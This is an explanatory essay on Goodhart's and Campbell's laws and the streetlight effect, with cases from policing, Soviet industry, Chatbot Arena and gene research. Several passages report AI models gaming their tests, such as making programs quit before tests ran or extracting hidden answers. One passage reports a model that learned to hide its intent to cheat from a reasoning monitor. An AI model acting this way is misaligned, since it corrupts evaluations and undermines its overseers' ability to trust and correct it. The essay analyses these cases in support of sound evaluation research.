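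Developers often try to prevent the decline by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, because some possible models will always earn an enormous reward and a small penalty while being no better than the original. They also found errors consistent with light tails in some existing reward models. But light tails guarantee improvement only if the errors are independent of quality, and an error such as overrating length is not.

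By 2025 the same problem had appeared in rewards that didn't depend on a model's opinion. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was being trained on programming tasks and earned a reward if its code passed a set of tests. It learned to pass the tests without doing the work, for example by making the program quit before they could run. Once it had learned such tricks, a passing test was no longer good evidence that the code worked.

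### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make an evaluation almost impossible to interpret. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

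METR's estimate depends on how it counts those runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR drops the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Dropping the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

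The score clearly didn't reflect the model's ability here, but METR's results don't establish that training caused the mismatch. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and the task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It judged the model's ability partly from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

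### When a target keeps working

A target can keep working when it is optimised, although some people take Strathern's sentence to mean that every target fails. In the bell-curve example, picking higher scores always leads to better candidates on average. Whether a real target keeps working depends on several things, even within the part of the goal that the measure covers.

The more selective the use of a measure, the smaller its errors have to be. A district that uses a reading test to offer extra help to the weakest fifth of pupils can tolerate a lot of noise in the scores. If it uses the same test to find the single best teacher among thousands, it will usually pick one who was lucky. A high correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't rule out the few very large errors that decide who comes top. These errors are also the hardest to study, because they are rare and nobody can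 observe the goal directly.

It also helps to optimise only within the range where someone has checked the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops early gets most of the benefit. To find the peak, the developer needs some fresh human judgements during training, because the proxy's score will keep rising past it.

A target is safer still if the easiest way to hit it is to do what it is supposed to encourage. People who want to pass a typing test practise typing. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof, so a model that makes a million attempts should gain nothing from the invalid ones unless the checker has a bug. Somebody still has to check that the model proved the theorem they wanted. METR's tasks lacked this protection, because finding the hidden answer was sometimes easier than writing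 the software.

Finally, people who rely on a measure need a second source of evidence that isn't a target. For AI developers, one such source is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Baker and colleagues used a second model to read this reasoning and flag any intention to cheat, which worked well. When they also trained the first model to avoid being flagged, it learned to hide its intentions and, under enough optimisation pressure, kept cheating. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. A future model with far fewer recorded incidents might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

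## Campbell's law: indicators corrupted by those they judge

By the early 1970s American officials were using figures such as the unemployment rate and the cost of living to help make decisions. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, suggested that such figures are something like votes in an election. People have a reason to tamper with votes because votes decide who gets jobs, money and power, and they have the same reason to tamper with a statistic that decides those things.

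This comparison led him to what is now called Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called this "two laws", the first about the number and the second about the activity it describes. A police force could falsify its crime figures without changing how it polices, or it could police differently and still report every figure honestly.

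Both laws are matters of degree. The first also predicts only pressure, which a well-protected indicator might withstand.

### False numbers

Campbell's first example came from Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions to keep elections honest and few to protect the census. Yet people were suspicious of the voting figures and widely trusted the census, even though it undercounted young Black men. Campbell thought they were right because votes had always had consequences, so people had always tried to corrupt them. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Even the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census was ignored for decades.

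This example is useful because it compares a high-stakes indicator with a low-stakes one in the same city. But it is evidence about which figures people trusted, and Campbell did not estimate how many votes were false.

Campbell's next example was the *clearance rate*, the proportion of crimes that the police solve, which put some police departments under heavy pressure when it was low. Drawing on a 1966 study by Jerome Skolnick, he described how officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the crime. Suppose people report 100 burglaries and the police solve 20, a clearance rate of 20%. If the police leave 50 of the unsolved burglaries out of their records, the rate doubles to 40%. Outsiders would struggle to catch this because only the police kept a list of complaints.

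In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors were paid according to how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that they had done what they promised, because the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. According to Campbell, most people found teaching the answers scandalous, but they disagreed about whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

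The contractors in Texarkana corrupted the score by changing what they taught, and didn't need to alter answer sheets as the staff in Atlanta did. Texarkana therefore illustrates Campbell's law as well as Goodhart's.

### Damaged work

The clearance rate also affected how the police and the courts treated criminals. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other burglaries, which the police then counted as solved, and he got a better deal if he confessed to more of them. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they hadn't committed, which inflated the clearance rate.

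In other cases the numbers may have been accurate. Campbell described a government employment office that judged its staff by how many cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When the measure was how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the people easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. People in the field called this "creaming".

Campbell found the same pattern in studies of Soviet industry. Planners could measure a factory's output by its value, its weight or the number of items, and each measure was useful until it became the official goal. When the goal was value, factories made a single product to avoid the delay of changing their tools. A nail factory made only its largest nails when the goal was weight, and only its smallest when it was the number of items. Campbell thought the US Army's count of enemy dead in Vietnam had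 distorted soldiers' aims in a similar way.

An auditor who weighed the nails would have found nothing wrong, because the factory had produced the tonnage it reported. An audit can keep the reported figure accurate, but it doesn't stop the factory from making the wrong nails.

Campbell said that he took his evidence seriously, "although it is predominantly anecdotal". His examples show that both kinds of damage can happen, but because he chose cases where something had gone wrong, they don't show how often a heavily used indicator stays uncorrupted. He also mentioned an apparent exception to his law, the cost-of-living index. Officials regularly used it in their decisions, yet it seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why. This suggests that how an institution collects a figure may matter as much as how heavily people rely on it.

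### How the law differs from Goodhart's

Campbell's law applies only when people have a stake in an indicator and some control over the number or the work behind it. Police officers who left complaints out of the records cared about the clearance rate because their superiors judged them by it. Goodhart's law doesn't require these conditions. The British savers who upset the Bank of England's predictions had no stake in the money supply figures.

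The second difference is that Campbell also predicted harm to the activity itself. The employment office, for example, might have given more help to the unemployed people it neglected if nobody had counted placements. Goodhart's law can hold even if people lose only a source of information, although the goal sometimes suffers too, as in the reward model experiments.

Campbell's law also applies to indicators that aren't formal targets. Cities aren't given population targets, but if a city's number of representatives depends on the census, its officials have a reason to want a high count.

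The blogger alexwlchan writes in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* that Goodhart's law describes the value of a measure, while Campbell's highlights the social pressure and corruption that the measure causes. The post quotes Cat Hicks's opinion that people who discuss Goodhart's law in the technology industry usually mean Campbell's.

Jeff Rodamar argued in a 2018 article that Campbell's law has a better claim than Goodhart's to have come first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart's remark in Sydney, but the date alone doesn't prove that this version contained the law.

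### Can a model in training fall under the law?

There is a reasonable case that Campbell's law can apply to an AI model. The OpenAI model that learned to make its programs quit before the tests could run was tampering with its own score, like a teacher who alters an answer sheet. A great deal depended on that score, because it was used to determine which behaviour the training would strengthen. Both halves of the law seem to apply, since the test results became false and the programming got worse.

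On the other hand, Campbell was writing about social indicators, social decisions and social processes. The Texarkana contractors wanted money before anyone offered to pay them for test scores, and they chose a dishonest way to get it. A reward in training, unlike a payment, would favour the same trick even in a model that wanted nothing. This objection would be weaker for a model that understood what its scores would be used for and cared about the result. But Goodhart's law already explains the OpenAI case without assuming anything about what the model wants.

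Model developers fit Campbell's law much more clearly. Their funding and reputation depend partly on benchmark scores, and they often have some control over which scores the public sees.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became one of the best-known rankings of AI models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model *i* a strength π such that

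P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Beating a strong opponent therefore counts for more than beating a weak one. On Arena's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began studying the site because it seemed to show one of their models to visitors less often than rival models.

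*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model under false names, then published a score only for the version they chose to release. It counted 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 by Google. It found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then released a model that took second place.

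Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

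LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The margins did overlap, since each was about 21 points either way, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep its best score benefits from such noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the scores of identical copies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of two copies would then score about 6 points above the average copy, and the best of 27 a little over 20 points above it. With four times as many votes, these gains would halve.

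The operators had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. One passage of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting the operators, replied that the result depended entirely on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen. Using real Arena data, the operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that even this would fade as new visitors voted on the released model.

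So luck probably gave a company tens of points at most, and only for a while. The operators also said that if the variants really differ, helping a company find its best one is part of what a benchmark is for. But new votes can only confirm that visitors to the site prefer the chosen variant, not that it is better for other purposes or that it is the model other people will get.

Meta's entry raised both problems. In April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick "customized" to "optimize for human preference". The operators planned to add the publicly downloadable version separately. More votes for the customised version would not have shown how good the downloadable one was.

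Willison was also disappointed that the operators did not address the withheld scores in their first reply. He argued that if companies can quietly drop their failures, the public loses a useful sign of how well each company is building models.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives a company more of the visitors' questions, which it can use to train its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. The operators replied that open models had received 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Most of the difference arises because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, which would bring their figure for open models to 38.6%.

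To find out how much the data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. They then compared each copy's answers with those of a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using another AI model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
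| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at the kind of question asked on Arena but no better at general knowledge. Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair point, but the researchers noted that ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do. They also found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

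Goodhart described this kind of gap between a measure and a goal. It would also support Campbell's second law if companies were putting effort into pleasing Arena's voters at the expense of more useful work. Singh and colleagues thought companies were probably using the data to gain an advantage, but couldn't observe this directly. Meta's customised model is the clearest sign of it.

Another of their complaints is about measurement error, which can be explained without either law. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Visitors' questions change over time, so a model that drops out early is never tested on the later ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

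### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. By October 2026 the operators, who now call the company and the site Arena, had acted on some of them:

| Recommendation | Rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena still reports private results only to the company, which can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies can test several, with no limit except Arena's capacity |
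| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | The policy has no such rule |
| Choose fairly which models to show | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model that the site retires | Arena keeps a public list |

The current rules come from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The equal chance of appearing is fairly new. Under LMArena's September policy (LMArena, 2025), a model's chance still rose with its score. The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

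Arena also introduced its own protections. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has marked a score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wanted a score for a model available early on the site had to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model. If the released version differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

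These changes deal well with lucky scores, and the written confirmation addresses the problem with Meta's entry. They do less about selective release. The operators say any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that their policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. But equal access to private testing doesn't help leaderboard readers, who still can't tell whether a company chose its model from two variants or thirty.

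Arena now earns revenue from companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation and that it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with. By October its valuation had reached $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. There is no evidence here that a customer has bought a better rank, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the scores. But Arena may find it harder to make companies publish their failures when it depends on them as customers.

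## The streetlight effect: searching where it is easy

People told the joke about the drunk long before anyone applied it to research. The encyclopedia article *Streetlight effect* cites a 1926 report of the Alabama State Bar Association, so lawyers were probably telling it by then. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used it to make a point about method in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He thought that what he called the "principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in behavioural science and much of the work on its logic.

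Kaplan used "logic" to mean the philosophy of science in which he had trained. Philosophers in that tradition liked to analyse statements such as "all crows are black", which are easy to formalise. Kaplan wanted to understand how working scientists reason, and he thought these philosophers were too far from scientific practice to explain it.

Kaplan also described a "law of the instrument", by which a small boy with a hammer finds that everything he meets needs pounding. A statistician who runs the same kind of analysis on every question is an example of this law. This differs from the streetlight effect, in which a statistician asks only the questions for which a dataset already exists.

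### What the drunk gets wrong

The streetlight effect is a mistake in choosing where to look. Searching where it is easy is wrong only when the ease doesn't make up for the lower chance of finding the answer.

The drunk wants his key and may know that it is across the street. His mistake differs from the McNamara fallacy, which is about what people treat as important. A general shows the streetlight effect if he believes that villagers' loyalty will decide a war but has his staff look for the causes of defeat in ammunition records because those are complete. He commits the McNamara fallacy only if he then plans the war as if loyalty made no difference.

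How foolish the drunk is depends on what he knows. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) argues that looking under the lamp is a self-deceptive waste of time if you know you lost your wallet in a dark alley, but a good way to start if you don't know where you lost it, as long as you are prepared to try the alley later. The drunk in *The drunk and the lamppost*, a version with a moral for people choosing a research area, is between these two cases. He is "pretty sure" his keys aren't under the lamp, and he refuses to search anywhere else.

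We can calculate when he should start under the lamp. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the key is there and a 90% chance that it is in the alley. Searching under the lamp takes 2 minutes and searching the alley takes 60.

- If he starts under the lamp, he spends 2 minutes there and, nine times out of ten, another 60 in the alley. That averages 56 minutes.
- If he starts in the alley, he spends 60 minutes there and, one time in ten, another 2 under the lamp. That averages 60.2 minutes.

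The man should start under the lamp, even though the key probably isn't there. A search should begin where the chance of success per minute is highest, and that chance is 5% under the lamp and 1.5% in the alley. With these search times, the lamp should come first whenever the chance that the key is there exceeds about 3%. His mistake is staying under the lamp into the third minute, when he has already searched the lit patch. If he would rather pay for a new lock than spend an hour searching in the dark, he should check the lit patch and then call a locksmith.

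Before we accuse a researcher of the streetlight effect for using an easily available dataset, we need at least a rough idea of how likely the dataset is to contain the answer and how hard it would be to look elsewhere.

### Five people and five projects

A search that is sensible for each person can still be bad for the group. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), an economics working paper last revised in June 2025, models how this happens when people share what they find.

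In the model, several people choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each value is, but not which project has which. The game has two periods:

1. In the first period, people choose projects one after another. They can see what the others before them chose, but not what it was worth. When everyone has chosen, they all learn the value of every project that somebody tried.
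2. In the second period, they choose again. They can take the best project found so far or try a new one.

Each person earns the value of both choices added together. If two people choose the same project, both get its full value, much as two scientists can both build on the same discovery.

Take five people and five projects. Each project has a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. An untried project is therefore worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.5 on average.

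If nobody has any data, all the projects look the same, so people lose nothing by each trying a different one, and they do. The chance that at least one of the five is high is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The best of the five is worth about 8.2 on average, and everyone can choose it in the second period. Each person therefore expects 3.5 + 8.2, or about 11.7.

Now suppose someone reveals a medium project before the game starts. A person who chooses it in both periods earns 10. If she tries a hidden project first, she earns 3.5 on average in the first period instead of 5. She has a 20% chance of finding a high project and earning 5 more in the second period, an average gain of 1. Exploring would earn her 9.5 on average, so she stays with the medium project. Everyone else reasons the same way, so they all earn 10 and nobody finds the best project.

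Her discovery would also have helped the other four, because all five could have switched to the high project. The expected benefit to the group is 5 and the cost is 1.5, but she bears the whole cost and gets only a fifth of the benefit. If she thinks others will explore, she has even less reason to do it herself, since she can wait and copy them. Economists call this *free riding*.

With these numbers, the outcome depends on what people learn before they start:

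| Project revealed | Average earnings per person | Chance that the group finds or already has a high project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 67% |
| Low | 11.1 | 59% |
| Medium | 10 | 0% |
| High | 20 | 100% |

Revealing a low project rules out one of the five places where a high one might be, but people still explore the other four. If a medium project is revealed, they don't explore at all. If four people had tried the four hidden projects while the fifth chose the medium one, the group would have averaged about 11.75 each.

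The trap exists only when the medium project is good enough to tempt each person but not good enough to make up for the lost discoveries, which here means a value between about 4.4 and 6.2. At 4, even someone acting alone would do better to explore. At 7, everyone would stay with the medium project and earn 14, more than they could expect without data.

Unlike Kaplan's drunkard, who finds nothing under the lamp, people in this model find something worth having and correctly calculate that they should take it. Someone working alone would even benefit from the data, earning 10 when she could otherwise expect 8.75. The loss arises because nobody pays people for what others learn from their attempts. People already know that the answer may lie elsewhere, so telling them would not help.

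### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment run from Vienna in December 2024, with 180 participants. Groups of five searched five mountains, each of which hid a gem. Participants knew each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Only some groups saw what one mountain held before they began.

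Showing a group a ruby cut its payoff by about 5% compared with showing it nothing. In rounds that had a diamond, showing a ruby cut the chance of finding the diamond by 56%. Groups that saw nothing found it every time, while groups that saw a ruby found it in about 46% of those rounds. The ruby raised earnings in the first period, but the groups lost more than that in the second. Showing a topaz made no significant difference.

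Groups that saw a ruby still tried about 45% of the hidden mountains, although the model predicted they would try none. Groups that saw nothing tried 83%. People who disliked risk were more likely to settle for the ruby. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a medium find discourages exploration, but some people evidently explore even when they shouldn't expect to gain by it, perhaps because they enjoy a gamble.

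Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain earned anything from it, a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points but no longer significantly lowered the group's payoff. When only the first person earned anything, the effect disappeared, because everyone had to find a different mountain anyway. These versions had only 120 rounds each, so the result with three earners is rather uncertain.

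The game was also much simpler than research. Participants knew the odds, had only five places to look, and could search any of them in one turn.

### Tangier disease and the mouse

For a messier test, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the search for genes that cause disease. Humans have over 19,000 protein-coding genes, and finding one that causes a disease can give drug developers a target.

Researchers studying the streetlight effect begin with two rare disorders. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Later work concentrated on that gene, and nobody identified the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Geneticists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, although the two diseases had received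 a similar number of publications. The cases illustrate the effect well, but the researchers who compared them chose them for that purpose.

The larger study used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. The researchers rated links in the top 10% of scores as high (a breakthrough), those in the next 30% as medium, and the rest as low. They sorted diseases by the best gene found by 2000, then looked at what happened up to 2019.

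In their headline result, a disease with a medium gene by 2000 was 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than one with only low genes, and breakthroughs came 2.8 years later on average. The paper's introduction gives the sample as 3,864 diseases, but its main table covers 4,760 and shows smaller effects of 11 points and 1.7 years. The headline figures match a separate analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. When the researchers included diseases with as few as six publications, the gap fell to 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

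Even a reliable gap wouldn't prove that early data caused the delay, because diseases with a medium gene may differ from the others in ways that also make their causes hard to find. To address this problem, the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects early discoveries but, they hoped, has no other connection with later ones.

For their instrument, the researchers used the fact that scientists can study a human gene more cheaply, and so tend to study it earlier, if mice have a version of it. For each disease, they calculated what share of the genes with a mouse version had medium scores. If the share is large, scientists are more likely to come across a gene with a medium score early, simply because it was convenient to study. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

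With this method, an early medium gene reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 60 points. That figure isn't comparable with the other two, because its comparison group includes diseases that already had a high gene by 2000. Those diseases had a breakthrough by definition, which makes a medium gene look worse. The instrument may also be connected with breakthroughs in another way, because if many of a disease's mouse-friendly genes are medium, fewer may be high, and researchers would then find fewer breakthroughs however widely they searched.

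The scores also reflect evidence gathered up to 2020. Scientists in 1995 couldn't know that a gene would end up with a medium score, and a gene's score can rise partly because more people have studied it. When the researchers used scores from 2015, the genes ranked in much the same order, but the gap shrank to about 5 points and was only weakly significant.

Perhaps some diseases have no high-value gene to find, so sticking with a medium-value one did no harm. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, finding a medium-value gene early was associated with a delay of only 0.7 years, which could easily be chance. This is a harsh test of the theory, though, because it excludes any disease for which the medium-value gene prevented a breakthrough altogether.

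There is better evidence that the search narrowed. In the years after researchers found a disease's first medium gene, the number of new genes they tried per paper fell by about 24% of the average, and it had not been falling before. So medium finds probably draw scientists away from untried genes, as the model predicts. The number of breakthroughs lost as a result is much less certain.

### Moving the lamp

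4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's blog post, points out that scientists, unlike the drunk, can build technology to help them search in the dark. The spaces they search, such as all possible theories of gravity, are far too large to search at random, so they need new ideas, mathematics or equipment before they can search properly. Physicists in the writer's own field spend most of their time on a theory that they know can't describe the real world.

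This can be a good use of their time if the methods they develop on the simple theory later work on a realistic one. But almost any easy project might turn out to be useful some day, so the defence needs a limit. Researchers who rely on it should be able to name the harder problem they hope to reach and try their methods on it from time to time. 4gravitons also accepts that scientists sometimes fool themselves into believing that an easy problem will do when only the hard one matters.

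Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that governments pay for "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole field evenly. Their examples include satellite images of the earth and the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes. But a map may not be enough. They cite an estimate that, more than two decades after the project, 1% of genes still attract 22% of all publications about genes. A map shows where each gene is but not which diseases it affects, and researchers may still prefer genes they already know something about.

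They also suggest that organisations delay releasing early results unless a project looks like a very strong lead. This works in the model because people who don't know about the medium project have no reason to crowd onto it. In practice, though, researchers who can't see one another's results will repeat failed experiments.

### Six AI researchers

AI tools may narrow what human scientists study, but AI systems that do research themselves can also search where it is easy. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung looked for this in AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. They worried that agents without a clear score to guide them would pursue easier questions and justify those questions as important.

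Du and Chung used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents run experiments, write papers and read one another's work. The agents use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Du and Chung added two features to make the agents persist with hard questions. A supervising agent keeps each research agent on its chosen direction for at least 60 of the 300 turns. Every 50 turns, each research agent must also review its own work as an outside human expert would.

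The test used the research questions from three published papers about AI. Du and Chung gave the agents each question and the materials to investigate it, but withheld the findings and cut off internet access. They had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items, and another AI model judged how many of these the agents' final reports contained and supported with evidence. Station recovered 62.7% of the items on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and between 14.4% and 20.6% for versions of AI Scientist-v2.

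The clearest sign of the streetlight effect came from the paper on which Station did worst, recovering 41.9%. The paper was about how certain neural networks store information over time and forget it. The agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, probably because a performance score let them measure their progress. They found some of the trade-offs between how much a network remembers and for how long, but only about 7% of the findings on how the more complex networks suddenly forget.

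The two added features seem to help. On a paper about whether a game-playing program makes plans, Station recovered 75.8% of the findings with them and 57.9% without them. One agent had been studying how the program keeps track of walls that never move, which had little to do with planning. After reviewing its work, the agent applied the same method to the boxes that the program has to push. But Du and Chung ran this comparison on only one of the papers, with three runs for each version, and they removed both features together, so nobody can yet tell how much each one contributed.

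They say the features reduce the streetlight effect without eliminating it. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 for focusing too much on minor details. Extra time didn't help much, since Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three papers after 100 turns.

Some of these failures may have another explanation. An agent that never explains sudden forgetting may have avoided the question because it was hard, or it may have tried and failed. Only avoiding the question would be the drunk's mistake. The shift towards improving memory looks like a choice of an easier question, but the missing explanations could also reflect a lack of ability. More persistence would help an agent that avoids hard questions, but it might waste time if the agent is unable to answer them.

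The streetlight effect also applies to Du and Chung's own test. They acknowledge that they counted rediscovered findings partly because these are easier to measure than the scientific value of everything the agents produced. This is a reasonable start, but an agent that found something important outside the published paper would have earned no credit for it. Experts would have to read the reports and judge the other discoveries one by one to find out whether any agent did.

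## When an omitted dimension meets optimisation

A target that covers only part of a goal can damage the rest of it. If a district pays teachers for reading scores, they may cut music lessons short to teach more reading. The McNamara fallacy and Goodhart's law are hardest to tell apart in such a case, because the district left music out of the target and pressure to meet the target then made music teaching worse. Economists explained how this happens with a model of employees who have several duties, and AI researchers later built on it.

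### Paying for half the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. Supporters of tying pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected test-based pay to make teachers drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' speaking and writing. The supporters' reasoning resembled the standard economic theory of the time, which treated a job as a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom split the job into teaching basic skills, which a test can measure, and teaching higher-order thinking, which they assumed no test could.

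A reward for the measured task makes the teacher work harder at it, but it can also draw effort away from the other task. If the test is perfectly accurate, their formula for the best reward simplifies to

reward = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills and B₂ is the value of a little more on thinking skills. The number *k* is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills.

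Suppose an extra hour of teaching basic skills is worth $20 to the district, and an extra hour of teaching thinking skills is worth $30. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best reward is $20 − $15, or $5. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −$10. That would mean charging teachers for good scores, which they could easily avoid by letting the scores fall, so the district should set the reward at zero. But if work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, *k* is negative and the reward should be more than $20.

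The reward should be smaller when the test is less accurate, because a cautious teacher's pay then depends partly on luck. Making the test more accurate removes that problem but does not change the term kB₂.

The effect is strongest when a worker can switch effort freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a building contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous, attentive to detail and helpful with advice. Even a small bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless without any care, the best contract is a fixed fee with no such bonus.

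This might explain why bonuses and penalties for timing are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. Another plausible explanation, which Holmstrom and Milgrom mention, is that homeowners often change the design halfway through and would void the clause. Their result depends on the contractor doing some decent work without a bonus. They assume that people don't mind working up to a point, and may even enjoy it.

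### Ten hours of planning

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to plan lessons. She spends *a* hours on reading, which the district measures, and *b* hours on music, which it doesn't. The value of her planning to her pupils is √a + √b, so each extra hour on a subject adds less than the one before. The reading score is √a, which is exactly the value of the hours she spends on reading.

| Hours on reading | Hours on music | Reading score | Value to pupils |
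|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split of the ten hours is best for the pupils. If the district rewards only the reading score and the teacher responds only to that reward, she spends all ten hours on reading. Compared with an even split, the score rises by 41% and the value to her pupils falls by 29%. A more accurate reading test would not help, because this one already measures reading without error.

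Moving the last hour from music to reading causes most of the damage. The pupils lose 0.84 from that move, compared with 0.23 from moving the first three hours. The district can therefore encourage reading quite strongly, provided that something stops the teacher from giving up music altogether.

The omission would do no harm if teaching music took none of her time. For example, if a local orchestra taught the pupils music for free, she would be right to spend all ten hours on reading.

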